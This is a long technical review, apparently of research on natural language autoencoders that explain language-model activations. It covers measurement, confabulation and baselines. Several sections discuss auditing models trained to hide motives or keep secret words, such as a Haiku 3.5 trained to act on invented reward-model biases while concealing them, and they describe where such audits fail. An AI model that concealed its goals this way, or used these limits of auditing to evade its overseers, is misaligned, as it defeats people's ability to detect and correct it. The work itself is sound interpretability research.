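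FVE figures are also easier to compare when they come from texts that the NLA didn't train on. The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* reports an FVE of 0.752 for Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B NLA on its training data. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports 0.712 for Anthropic's public checkpoints on held-out texts.

### What changed in the Claude NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five evaluations on checkpoints of their three Claude NLAs. In each, a grader uses the explanation to work out something the researchers already know about the input, such as a property of the text. CoT Hints uses about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square either always marks the right option or always marks a wrong one, and the grader has to work out which from the explanation.

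Scores on the five evaluations rose as the FVE increased from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start towards its final 0.6–0.8. Some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA's classification score rose from 83 to 86 per cent, so most of its final score came from the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may lack the remaining information, that the test may be noisy, or that some information may be hard to put into words.

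The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but scored best on four of the five evaluations. FVE is therefore much more useful for tracking one NLA through training than for choosing between NLAs for different models.

Better evidence that training adds content comes from the version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their auditing exercise. This model had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that score another model's answers during training. The NLA's training texts didn't include these documents, so nothing in them would have prompted the teacher to mention the study. Yet terms related to the hidden motive generally became more common in the explanations as the NLA's training went on, and some explanations named the Oxford study.

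The count came from string matching, and it spiked about halfway through training for reasons the researchers don't understand. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it too had learned about the study. It may have picked up something vaguer from the activation and supplied the name from its own weights. The rise in the count makes only one explanation unlikely, which is that the verbalizer inherited a habit from its teacher.

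Writing quality declined steadily in the Claude NLAs, which is unsurprising because the reward doesn't require good prose. Rewriting the explanations to remove contradictions lowered the FVE substantially, and the loss may have grown later in training. Contradictory claims can help a reconstructor. An explanation that places an event at both Berkeley and Loyola Chicago must be wrong about at least one, but the two names together may convey "an American university" better than either would alone. Editing explanations to make them easier to read may therefore remove information.

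### Scores that rise, stall or fall

Bazzani and Mossing tracked a wider range of abilities through 500 iterations of reconstruction training on Qwen3-8B. They averaged the results over 12 runs, with three random seeds for each of four training recipes. Scores on every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 iterations, then diverged.

| What the explanation should reveal | After iteration 100 |
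|---|---|
| The secret word that a model has learned to keep | Kept improving for most of the run |
| A concept whose vector the researchers added to the activations | Kept improving for most of the run |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed flat |
| The age group of a blog's author | Stayed flat |
| A plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem | Declined |
| The period in which a book was written | Declined |

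Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations. The two scores may have stayed flat because the activations contain no more of the relevant information, and changes to the training recipe didn't help with either. Predicting the effect of a hint also requires knowing what the model would have done without it, and a separate study by Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs and several other tools did not improve such predictions beyond what the transcript alone allowed. Even Claude Opus 4.8, given the full text, guesses the bloggers' ages much less well than it guesses a book's period. Training a probe for age would test more directly whether the activations lack the information, because a probe that clearly beat the NLA would show that they hold more than the NLA reports.

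The target model is frozen, so its activations contain the same information at iteration 500 as at iteration 100, when the verbalizer reported it better. Information missing from the activations therefore can't explain a decline. Bazzani and Mossing's second explanation, already mentioned for the books, is that the verbalizer dropped this information in favor of details more useful for reconstruction.

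The maths score may also have fallen because training made the sampled explanations more alike. The problems come from a benchmark called MATH, and Qwen has to answer without written working. The researchers sample five explanations of the activation just before the answer and count a success if any of them describes a plausible method. If each sample independently had a 20 per cent chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). If training made all five nearly identical, the score would fall towards 20 per cent without any single explanation becoming less accurate. GRPO often reduces variety, so a builder should also report the success rate of single samples. The test of historical periods doesn't score the best of several samples, so reduced variety wouldn't explain its decline.

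The scores for secret words and added concepts suggest a third possibility, that the reward favours reporting some information but the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to do so. More training or a better training algorithm should help in these cases.

No single checkpoint was best for everything, so Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing NLAs on a wide range of evaluations. An auditor looking for a concealed word would want a checkpoint from late in the run, while someone studying unwritten mathematical reasoning might do better with one from around iteration 100. Choosing a checkpoint by FVE alone ignores these differences.

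### More information alongside more false claims

Lek and colleagues scored usefulness, support and writing separately, since a single overall score would mix them together. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the judge and limited what it could see for each quality. To judge usefulness, it read only the explanation and answered a question about the source text or about what the target model did next. For support, it compared each claim in the explanation with the source text. For writing, it read only the explanation and listed unclear wording, contradictions and padding.

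One of their examples shows why the distinction matters. A text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that the text gives someone's real name, but it lists Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These names fail the support test because they contradict the source, and the writing test because they contradict each other. The explanation could still help someone tell whether the text names a person.

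To measure usefulness, the judge answers questions from 12 classification tasks, picks the real continuation of a text from ten candidates, and predicts whether the target model answered a user, refused or asked for clarification. The next table shows results for Anthropic's released NLAs and the three that Lek and colleagues trained with the ordinary recipe. The last two columns show how many of the checkable claims the source contradicted or failed to support, and how much of the explanation those claims took up.

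| NLA | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour (F1) | False or unsupported claims | Share of tokens in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Released, Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Released, Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Released, Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1% | 76.4% | 56.9% |
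| Retrained, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 68.3% |
| Retrained, Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 44.2% |
| Retrained, Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 41.5% |

On average, more than half of the text in the released explanations belongs to claims that the source doesn't support. Yet the judge could nearly always find the right continuation. If the other candidates are about different subjects, knowing the topic may be nearly enough to do this, so high scores don't show that an explanation captures the details of a passage.

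Lek and colleagues therefore built 658 pairs of similar texts with opposite answers to the same question. For instance, one text might say that Alice lent Bob a book, and the other that Bob lent one to Alice. They compare how well the judge answers with the right explanation and with the explanation of the other text:

separation = log p(correct answer | own explanation) − log p(correct answer | other text's explanation)

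An explanation that mentioned only a book loan would score 0. Across the three target models, the average separation was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats (natural-log units) after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within a few hundred updates.

The log scale makes this improvement look larger than a reader would find it. The judge chooses between two answers and is at chance without an explanation, so the right explanation can raise the correct answer's log-probability by at most ln 2, or 0.69. The wrong explanation can lower it without limit, and most of the increase in separation came from wrong explanations lowering it further. With the right explanations, the average log-probabilities correspond to a probability of 60 to 67 per cent for the correct answer after the warm start and 68 to 82 per cent late in training. Reconstruction training made the explanations more specific to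 their texts, but a good part of that specificity came from the warm start.

Alongside the increase in unsupported claims described earlier, each explanation gained between 0.7 and 1 writing defects during training. Lek and colleagues combine the two in an index:

I(t) = ½ · [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

R(t) is the share of claims at step t that the source contradicts or doesn't support, D(t) is the number of writing defects per explanation, and step 0 is the end of the warm start. The correlation between this index and the FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

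These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. The index also depends more on writing than on truth, because R started so high that it grew by a factor of at most about 1.2, while the number of defects roughly doubled or more. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction must come with more confabulation, and a different reward they tested, Flow-NLA, weakened the connection.

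The separation levelled off after about 200 of the 1,600 updates. A builder can plot it alongside the share of unsupported claims to check whether later updates still add useful information, and stop training early if they add only errors.

### Why accounts of confabulation differ

Reconstruction training left the rate of false claims roughly flat in the Claude NLAs but raised it in the open models. The studies differ in almost every way that could affect this result.

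| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Zhang and Turner | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | Three Claude models | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 in the detailed analysis | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| What counts against an explanation | Claims that are false of the text | Low scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for nonsense | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
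| Effect of reconstruction training | Roughly flat | Supported claims fall by almost two thirds | Unsupported claims rise by up to 11 points |

The increase in Qwen2.5-7B is fairly well established, since two groups found it independently with different teachers, judges and definitions. Its size is less certain. Zhang and Turner's judge scored nonsense as 0, so worse writing would lower their figure even if the verbalizer was no less accurate than before. Lek and colleagues count writing defects separately, which may be one reason they found a smaller change.

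The mix of claims also affects overall support, because claims about themes are right more often than claims about details. Suppose the text supports 64 per cent of a warm-started NLA's claims about themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details, the same rates as for the Opus 4.6 NLA. If 40 per cent of its claims are about themes and the rest are about details, the text supports 40 per cent of its claims overall. If training reduces the share about themes to 20 per cent, overall support falls to 32 per cent, although claims of each type are as reliable as before.

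Lek and colleagues found that explanations became more specific to their texts. An NLA that names more people and places has more chances to be wrong, so its overall error rate may well rise even if it is no less accurate on any type of claim. Reporting the number of claims of each type and the error rate for each would distinguish this from a real loss of accuracy.

The choice of target model could also explain the difference. A Claude verbalizer may be better at turning a vague signal into a correct statement. The training algorithm may also differ, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues specify GRPO only for their open models. But size alone doesn't prevent unsupported claims, because the released NLA for Llama-3.3-70B did no better on them than the one for the much smaller Gemma-3-27B.

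Bazzani and Mossing evaluated the accuracy of claims, among other measures, and report that every evaluation improved during the first 100 iterations. If that includes claim accuracy, false claims became less common early in training, at least for Qwen3-8B. Their judge grades only claims about the text so far, not predictions about how it will continue, which is another difference from Zhang and Turner's method.

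The simplest way to settle the matter would be to have one judge evaluate the saved explanations from all of these NLAs, both at the warm start and at the end of training. Until someone does this, a builder working with a small open model should expect reconstruction training to make false claims somewhat more common. For a model as capable as Opus 4.6, the evidence suggests only that the training won't eliminate false claims.

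### A format that training keeps

The layout of explanations changes much less than their accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing print explanations from the end of their runs, and the last paragraph still begins with "Final token", as expected from their teacher's prompt. This holds even for an NLA that received an extra reward for accurate claims throughout training. That reward made the claims vaguer but kept the three-part structure.

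In an analysis of about 40,000 explanations from Anthropic's released NLA for Gemma-3-12B, almost all began with a sentence on the type of document, then gave a quotation with a comment, and ended with a paragraph on the last token. About 80 per cent of the explanations for chats began with the word "Structured", compared with 7 per cent for other texts. Examining the warm-start checkpoint would show whether this opening came from the teacher or developed later, perhaps because it helps the reconstructor recognize a chat.

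The same analysis produced the earlier finding that reconstruction depends mostly on the last paragraph. Replacing a paragraph with one from a randomly chosen explanation consistently gave worse reconstructions than deleting it, so the reconstructor uses the paragraphs' content and not just their presence.

Shuffling the snippets did little harm in the Claude NLAs, even though the reconstructor learned from summaries that all ended the same way. This suggests that the content of the last paragraph matters more than its position, and that the teacher's format does not force the information there.

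The final token probably matters under any format, because much of an activation concerns the current word and what can follow it. In the Qwen3-8B runs with the strictest length penalty, the verbalizer usually wrote only the final token or a few words repeating the end of the input. This information therefore raises the reward even when there is no room for the teacher's layout. The teacher's instruction gave the final token its own paragraph, and moving it would not have raised the reward.

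If deleting the paragraphs on genre and theme barely changes the reconstruction, the reward does little to correct them, and they can keep the teacher's way of describing a text almost unchanged. They may still be accurate, since themes were the most reliable type of claim in the Opus 4.6 NLA. Deletion also underestimates their importance when the last paragraph repeats the theme, as in an explanation that predicts "Korean culture" will follow "awareness of".

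A builder can separate these possibilities by training two NLAs on different teacher summaries. The first would learn from summaries that begin with the final token, and the second from summaries that never mention it. If the final token appears in the second NLA's explanations after reconstruction training, the reward put it there. If the first NLA's explanations still begin with the final token throughout training, the teacher determines its position. Deleting each paragraph of the explanations in turn, both at the warm-start checkpoint and after training, would show whether training moved information into the paragraphs that auditors read most closely.

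## Testing whether explanations say more than the input text does

An explanation can be accurate, and more specific after reconstruction training, but still give an auditor no new information, because the auditor already has the text the target model was reading. For example, anyone who reads a passage about the Joseon dynasty can see that it concerns Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all five evaluations they used to track their NLAs. Researchers can therefore use those evaluations to rank checkpoints, but not to show that an auditor needs an explainer.

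A text-only baseline tests whether explanations add information by giving a reader only the input text and checking whether the reader does just as well. Researchers can also check explanations for content that neither the text nor the teacher could have supplied, such as a word the target model has learned to keep secret.

### Tests that the text alone can pass

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) adds a text-only baseline to a test that earlier work had used to show that explainers succeed. In this test, the target model reads a text that mentions a subject, such as the United States, and the explainer has to name a related fact, in this case the currency. Li and colleagues tested an explainer trained on Pan and colleagues' questions, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without training it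 for the purpose. The baseline was the same language model, given the text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The explainer is a copy of the target model, so it can already name the currency of the United States and only has to recover the country's name from the activations. To check that this is possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from activations at one layer, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This method did at least as well as the trained explainer on four of the six kinds of fact and worse on the two about athletes. The result doesn't prove that the explainer works by reconstructing the input text,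 but a good score on this test can't rule that out.

The FVE also needs a text-only baseline. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on unseen documents. Many NLAs score only slightly higher. Explanations from their ordinary NLA repeat just 2.8 consecutive tokens of the source on average, so copying doesn't explain its score, but an explanation could convey the same information by paraphrasing. Builders who report an FVE should therefore also report the FVE that a reconstructor reaches from a short piece of the raw text.

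### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

The cause of a model's behaviour is often hard to see in a transcript, so an explainer could add more by identifying it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a pipeline that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and edits the prompts to learn what causes it. For example, Gemma-3-27B described a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the pipeline renamed the two parameters to a and b, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

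These experiments provide questions with known answers. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept only clear cases, in which the measured change was at least 50 points or at most 15. Some predictors could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) up to five times. An SAE breaks an activation into a list of labelled features. One call to the NLA could return explanations for 32 token positions.

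The table gives the AUC for 1,294 proposed edits to prompts for Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA made Gemini much worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target model, and when Opus had more tool calls or more token positions.

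The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never identified the feature as the cause. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found only 3 for which an explanation stated the cause. Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30 per cent of those that didn't. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. This is unsurprising, since the reconstructor needs information about an activation's contents rather than their causes.

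Explanations sometimes misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations at that point described listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. With only the transcript, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer. Overall, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on those that didn't.

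Other cases were successful. In one, Gemma misinterpreted a code snippet as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and every explanation repeated that idea without mentioning the surrounding context. Opus correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the association and would make the same mistake if given the code alone.

The CHIVE result is strong evidence against relying on NLA explanations to learn why a model did something. It is weaker evidence about whether the explanations contain information beyond the input text, because a single activation may contain little about what the model would have done with a different prompt. The effects of some edits may also be impossible to predict without running the model on the edited prompt.

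Karvonen and colleagues also ran a baseline for the case studies in which NLAs had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which were trained before the NLA paper came out, and asked for five possible causes. For the English prompts answered in Russian, the faulty training data was among the first three guesses in 10 of 10 attempts by Opus 4.1 and 6 of 10 by Opus 4.5. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An auditor would also have to choose among the guesses, and the early references to Russian in the NLA explanations were a reason to choose the faulty training data. Still, the baseline results weaken the audit as evidence that NLAs suggest ideas nobody would otherwise have had.

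### Attributes that the target model can't report

Bazzani and Mossing obtained a more favourable result using 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by people with nine different native languages. They removed documents that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group, period or native language from either the document or NLA explanations of activations at a few random positions in it. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations than with the documents for almost all of the 32 prompt wordings they tried, so an unlucky prompt can't account for the difference.

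Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the information. The explanations revealed something that Qwen had picked up from the text but could not report when asked. This kind of result would matter more for auditing the most capable model available, since an auditor of a small model could have a stronger model read the text. But Bazzani and Mossing say these particular attributes wouldn't work as a test for the most capable model, because it can already name them.

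The comparison also favours the explanations in two ways. Qwen received eight sampled explanations for each position, or 32 to 64 per document. The verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen but was then trained to describe texts, using summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for 100,000 documents. Some of the gain may come from this training and the number of explanations rather than from access to activations.

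A builder could test this by training another copy of Qwen to write the same summaries from the text itself, then sampling the same number per document. If Qwen identified native languages equally well from these summaries, the activations would have contributed nothing beyond what a model trained this way could get from the text.

### Changing the model and keeping the text

A cleaner test keeps the text and the explainer the same and changes only the target model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for four open models. They fine-tuned three copies of each model, one to keep the word "moon" secret, one "ship" and one "snow". The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models.

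Torrielli and colleagues then gave the three copies identical prompts that asked for the secret but contained none of the secret words. The explanations mentioned the copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. The text, the teacher and the verbalizer's weights were the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from the activations. This result separates the possible sources more clearly than any other in this section.

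It still concerns content that is unusually easy to spot. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a conspicuous concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for a word that doesn't fit. In the behaviours that CHIVE found, the cause was usually something in the prompt, so no word stood out. Even for secret words, at least three quarters of positions didn't reveal the word, and the released NLAs invent many other words that appear nowhere in the prompt. An auditor who didn't already suspect "moon" would need to see it recur or compare explanations from several models.

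Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations mention concepts added directly to a model's activations rather than through training. They added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 while it read unrelated web pages. Their ordinary NLA, trained on layer 24, mentioned the concept more reliably when given an activation from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. It also named six of the secret words more reliably from an early layer. An explanation may therefore omit a concept only because the concept was clearer at another layer.

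Subtracting one model's activation from another's removes most of what the text contributes. If h′ is the activation of the fine-tuned model at some position and h is that of the original model for the same text, the explainer receives

Δ = h′ − h

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave activation differences to the released NLAs for 20 secret words in each of four models. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as one for a story set at an Icelandic lighthouse. For most of the models, at least some explanations named the secret word, most often at positions before the user's message, where the activations cannot depend on the request.

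An NLA never trains on differences between activations, so it could have produced nonsense when given one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of explanations named the expected answer, such as "queen", and very few mentioned the subtracted word. The explanations therefore reflect the arithmetic, although the explainer has also learned these analogies and might complete some of them on its own.

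They also counted how often the explanations for each model mentioned the other models' secret words. "Book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" came up often whichever word a model was hiding. Someone who tested only the model that hid "book" would have counted these mentions as successes.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then continued training the NLAs on differences for six secret words, with a bonus for naming the right word, and tested them on seven other words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of explanations that named the right word, averaged over all token positions, rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent, while mentions of wrong words mostly stayed below 2 per cent. This suggests that the NLA got better at reading differences rather than just naming more objects. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

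A broader change was harder to identify. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, training that makes a model behave badly more generally. An auditing agent had to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Five prompts to both models, no activations | 1.80 |
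| NLA explanations of differences | 2.67 |
| Activation oracle answers about differences | 3.18 |
| Activation Difference Lens, a set of simpler readouts combined with steering | 3.55 |

The agent learned more from the explanations than from a few conversations with the models. But nearly all the explanations opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, if at all. The agent took the recurring labels to be the main finding. The teachers' prompts encourage such labels, so the NLA probably scored lower because of a format it inherited from the teachers.

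### Content from the explainer's own weights

An explainer can also add facts it learned during its own training. Li and colleagues tested for this with PersonaQA, a set of invented biographies that give each person six attributes, such as a country and a favourite food. The target model had learned the biographies, but the explainer, trained on Pan and colleagues' questions, had not. The explainer gave the right country 72 per cent of the time when the attributes matched what a person's name suggested, but 3 per cent of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. It got nothing right when both the names and the attributes were made up.

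Given activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, the explainer was better at naming the original attributes, which that model had never learned, than the shuffled ones. It had apparently recovered the person's name and guessed the attributes from it.

Li and colleagues then trained the explainer on facts about made-up people. Its accuracy over the six attributes averaged 24 per cent when the target model had also learned the facts and 27 per cent when it had not. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers. There is no sign that the explainer used what the target model knew.

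These models had eight billion parameters, and activation oracles with broader training have recovered a little information of this kind. The activations may also have contained little of this information, since linear probes were right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time. The experiment still shows that an explainer can state a fact about a person that the target model does not contain.

This possibility complicates the best-known success of NLAs in a staged audit, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained on the invented documents about an Oxford study. These documents listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding that it was doing so.

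Some of the NLA's explanations named the study even for ordinary auditing prompts. The NLA had trained only on generic text that did not include the documents, so this information could not have come from the teacher. It could still have come from the verbalizer's weights, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model.

The strongest evidence that the activations contributed to the explanations is that the result depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through did not produce terms related to reward models, although they often mentioned the model's individual preferences. These NLAs would have had the same knowledge in their weights, so that knowledge alone doesn't produce those terms. Earlier work with a different method also found a feature for reward-model bias near the middle of the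 model but not in later layers.

Something in the middle-layer activation therefore probably prompts the verbalizer to mention reward models. But the activation may not identify the Oxford study, because the verbalizer could have supplied the name itself. The comparison between layers also relies on separate training runs, and mentions of these terms rose and fell unpredictably even within one run.

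An SAE trained on the same generic text at the same layer yielded features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. An SAE doesn't start from a copy of the target model, so it didn't inherit any knowledge of the study. If the NLA's advantage came from its weights, we would expect the SAE to miss this concept. But SAEs also tend to miss concepts that are rare in their training text, so this result doesn't establish where the advantage came from.

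The source may not matter much for the auditors' purpose, which was to find out whether the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. A copy of the model can name the study, which is good evidence that the model had. The explanation is much weaker evidence that the model was internally representing the study when it added chocolate to a recipe.

The experiments on invented people, secret words and Haiku 3.5 cover most combinations of what the explainer and the target model know.

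| | Target model learned the fact | Target model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer learned it | Made-up people: 24% correct. Haiku 3.5: some explanations name the study | Made-up people: 27% correct. Haiku 3.5: no result |
| Explainer did not | Made-up people: 0% correct. Secret words: named at 12–25% of positions | Secret words: named at no more than 2.8% of positions |

The results in the bottom left differ partly because "moon" is an ordinary word from the explainer's training data, while a made-up food is not. But the explainer also failed on shuffled attributes with ordinary names, so this can't be the whole reason. A model trained to hint at the moon probably represents it strongly at many positions, whereas a model may retrieve somebody's favourite food only when a question requires it. The explainers also had different training. The Oxford study is an intermediate case, because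 an ordinary explainer's training data covers Oxford, reward models and bias, but not this combination of them.

Two more runs would fill in the missing results for Haiku 3.5. In the first, an NLA for the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would explain the audited model's activations. If its explanations mentioned reward-model bias, the activations must contain that idea. In the second, the audited model's NLA would explain the ordinary model's activations. If its explanations still named the Oxford study, the name would be coming from the NLA's weights.

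Reusing an NLA on a different version of its target model often works. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma models reconstructed activations from the secret-word models about as well as those from the original models, or better. For Llama-3.3-70B, the FVE fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts that asked for the secret. The Qwen NLA was useless on a version of its target model that had been extensively further trained on code. Haiku's synthetic documents and later reinforcement learning may have changed it more than secret-word training changes a model. Measuring the FVE on the swapped activations first would show whether the NLA reconstructs them well enough for a failure to mention the study to count as evidence.

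## Testing single claims against the activation

An auditor who reads that the target model took a user for a native Russian speaker needs to know whether to believe that sentence. The FVE can't show this, because it measures how well whole explanations work. GRPO also gives each explanation a single reward and makes all its tokens more or less likely together, so a false sentence in an otherwise useful explanation becomes more likely too.

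Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn about details from an explanation alone. A language model wrote short, true accounts of details in 96 chat conversations, such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account, each with one or two claims changed. Another language model acted as judge. It read the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and chose an account. The score is the share of false versions that rank below the true account, and a judge choosing at random would score 0.5 on average.

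The wording of the accounts can give the answer away, so Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations of other conversations. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right explanation covers:

gain = (score with right explanation − score with wrong one) / (1 − score with wrong one)

With the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the two scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12 per cent. For Gemma-3-12B the gain was 26 per cent. When the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, the gain for Qwen was 73 per cent. On the original test, a judge who read the conversation itself gained nearly 100 per cent. The explanations are therefore much better for identifying a conversation than for determining its details. The verbalizer may not be the only cause of the low gains, since an activation near the end of a conversation needn't contain what the user asked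 for at the start. A linear probe on the same activations gained only 17 per cent.

### Deleting a claim

The simplest test of a single claim is to delete it, run the rest of the explanation through the reconstructor and see whether the error rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the claims and check them against the source. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim, which makes sense because even a wrong title like "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" indicates that the text is about Korean history.

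These differences were noisy for individual claims, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". Repetition is probably one reason. All five snippets about the carrot couplet mention a rabbit, so deleting one snippet might change little even if the rabbit is essential to the reconstruction. An auditor should delete every mention of a claim at once. Deletion also changes the length and layout of the explanation, so the auditor should compare its effect with that of deleting other passages of similar length.

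Averaging over many explanations makes the test more useful. For example, an auditor could delete statements about being tested from several hundred explanations and check whether the average reconstruction error rises. If it doesn't, the reconstructor isn't using these statements, and they may be left over from the warm start. A rise would show that they carry information about the activation, but that information might only be that the text is laid out like a benchmark.

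### Looking for the claim at nearby tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token's activation appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The researchers now give more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several positions.

Recurrence helps because the verbalizer samples a new explanation each time. Suppose the activations at two positions encode only that a text is about an American university, and the verbalizer names Cornell one time in fifty. If the samples are independent, it will name Cornell at both positions once in 2,500 texts. It will mention an American university nearly every time, so the part of a claim that recurs is more likely to be in the activations.

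The test fails when the verbalizer tends to make the same guess. If it writes "Berkeley" for 60 per cent of unnamed American universities, the name will appear at about six of the ten positions and look well supported. An inherited habit would recur even more reliably, because the same verbalizer produces all ten explanations. For example, most explanations of chats by the released Gemma-3-12B NLA begin with "Structured", but the repetition doesn't make the word more informative.

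An auditor should also count how often the claim appears for other texts. A claim that appears at eight positions out of ten means little if it appears just as often for unrelated documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar comparison when early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A general habit of guessing users' native languages would not produce that pattern.

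### Rewording the explanation

A claim's meaning matters only if the reconstructor relies on meaning. The Claude NLAs' reconstructors largely do, since rewording the explanations or shuffling their snippets barely lowered the FVE, and this drop did not grow during training. Dingeto tested a wider set of changes to the explanations on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the reconstruction score that remained |
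|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

Ordinary meaning depends on word order, so the damage from shuffling words isn't evidence of a secret code. Shuffling whole snippets, as in the Claude test, leaves each sentence intact.

Denamganaï obtained a similar result for the same NLA with a different measure: how far rewording an explanation moves its reconstruction, as a percentage of the angle between that reconstruction and the reconstruction of an unrelated explanation. The typical paraphrase moved it by 2 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for shuffled words. But 5 per cent of paraphrases moved it by more than 25 per cent, even though a judge had accepted them as faithful, and a reader can't tell in advance which ones will do this. An auditor should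 try several rewordings before concluding anything about one explanation.

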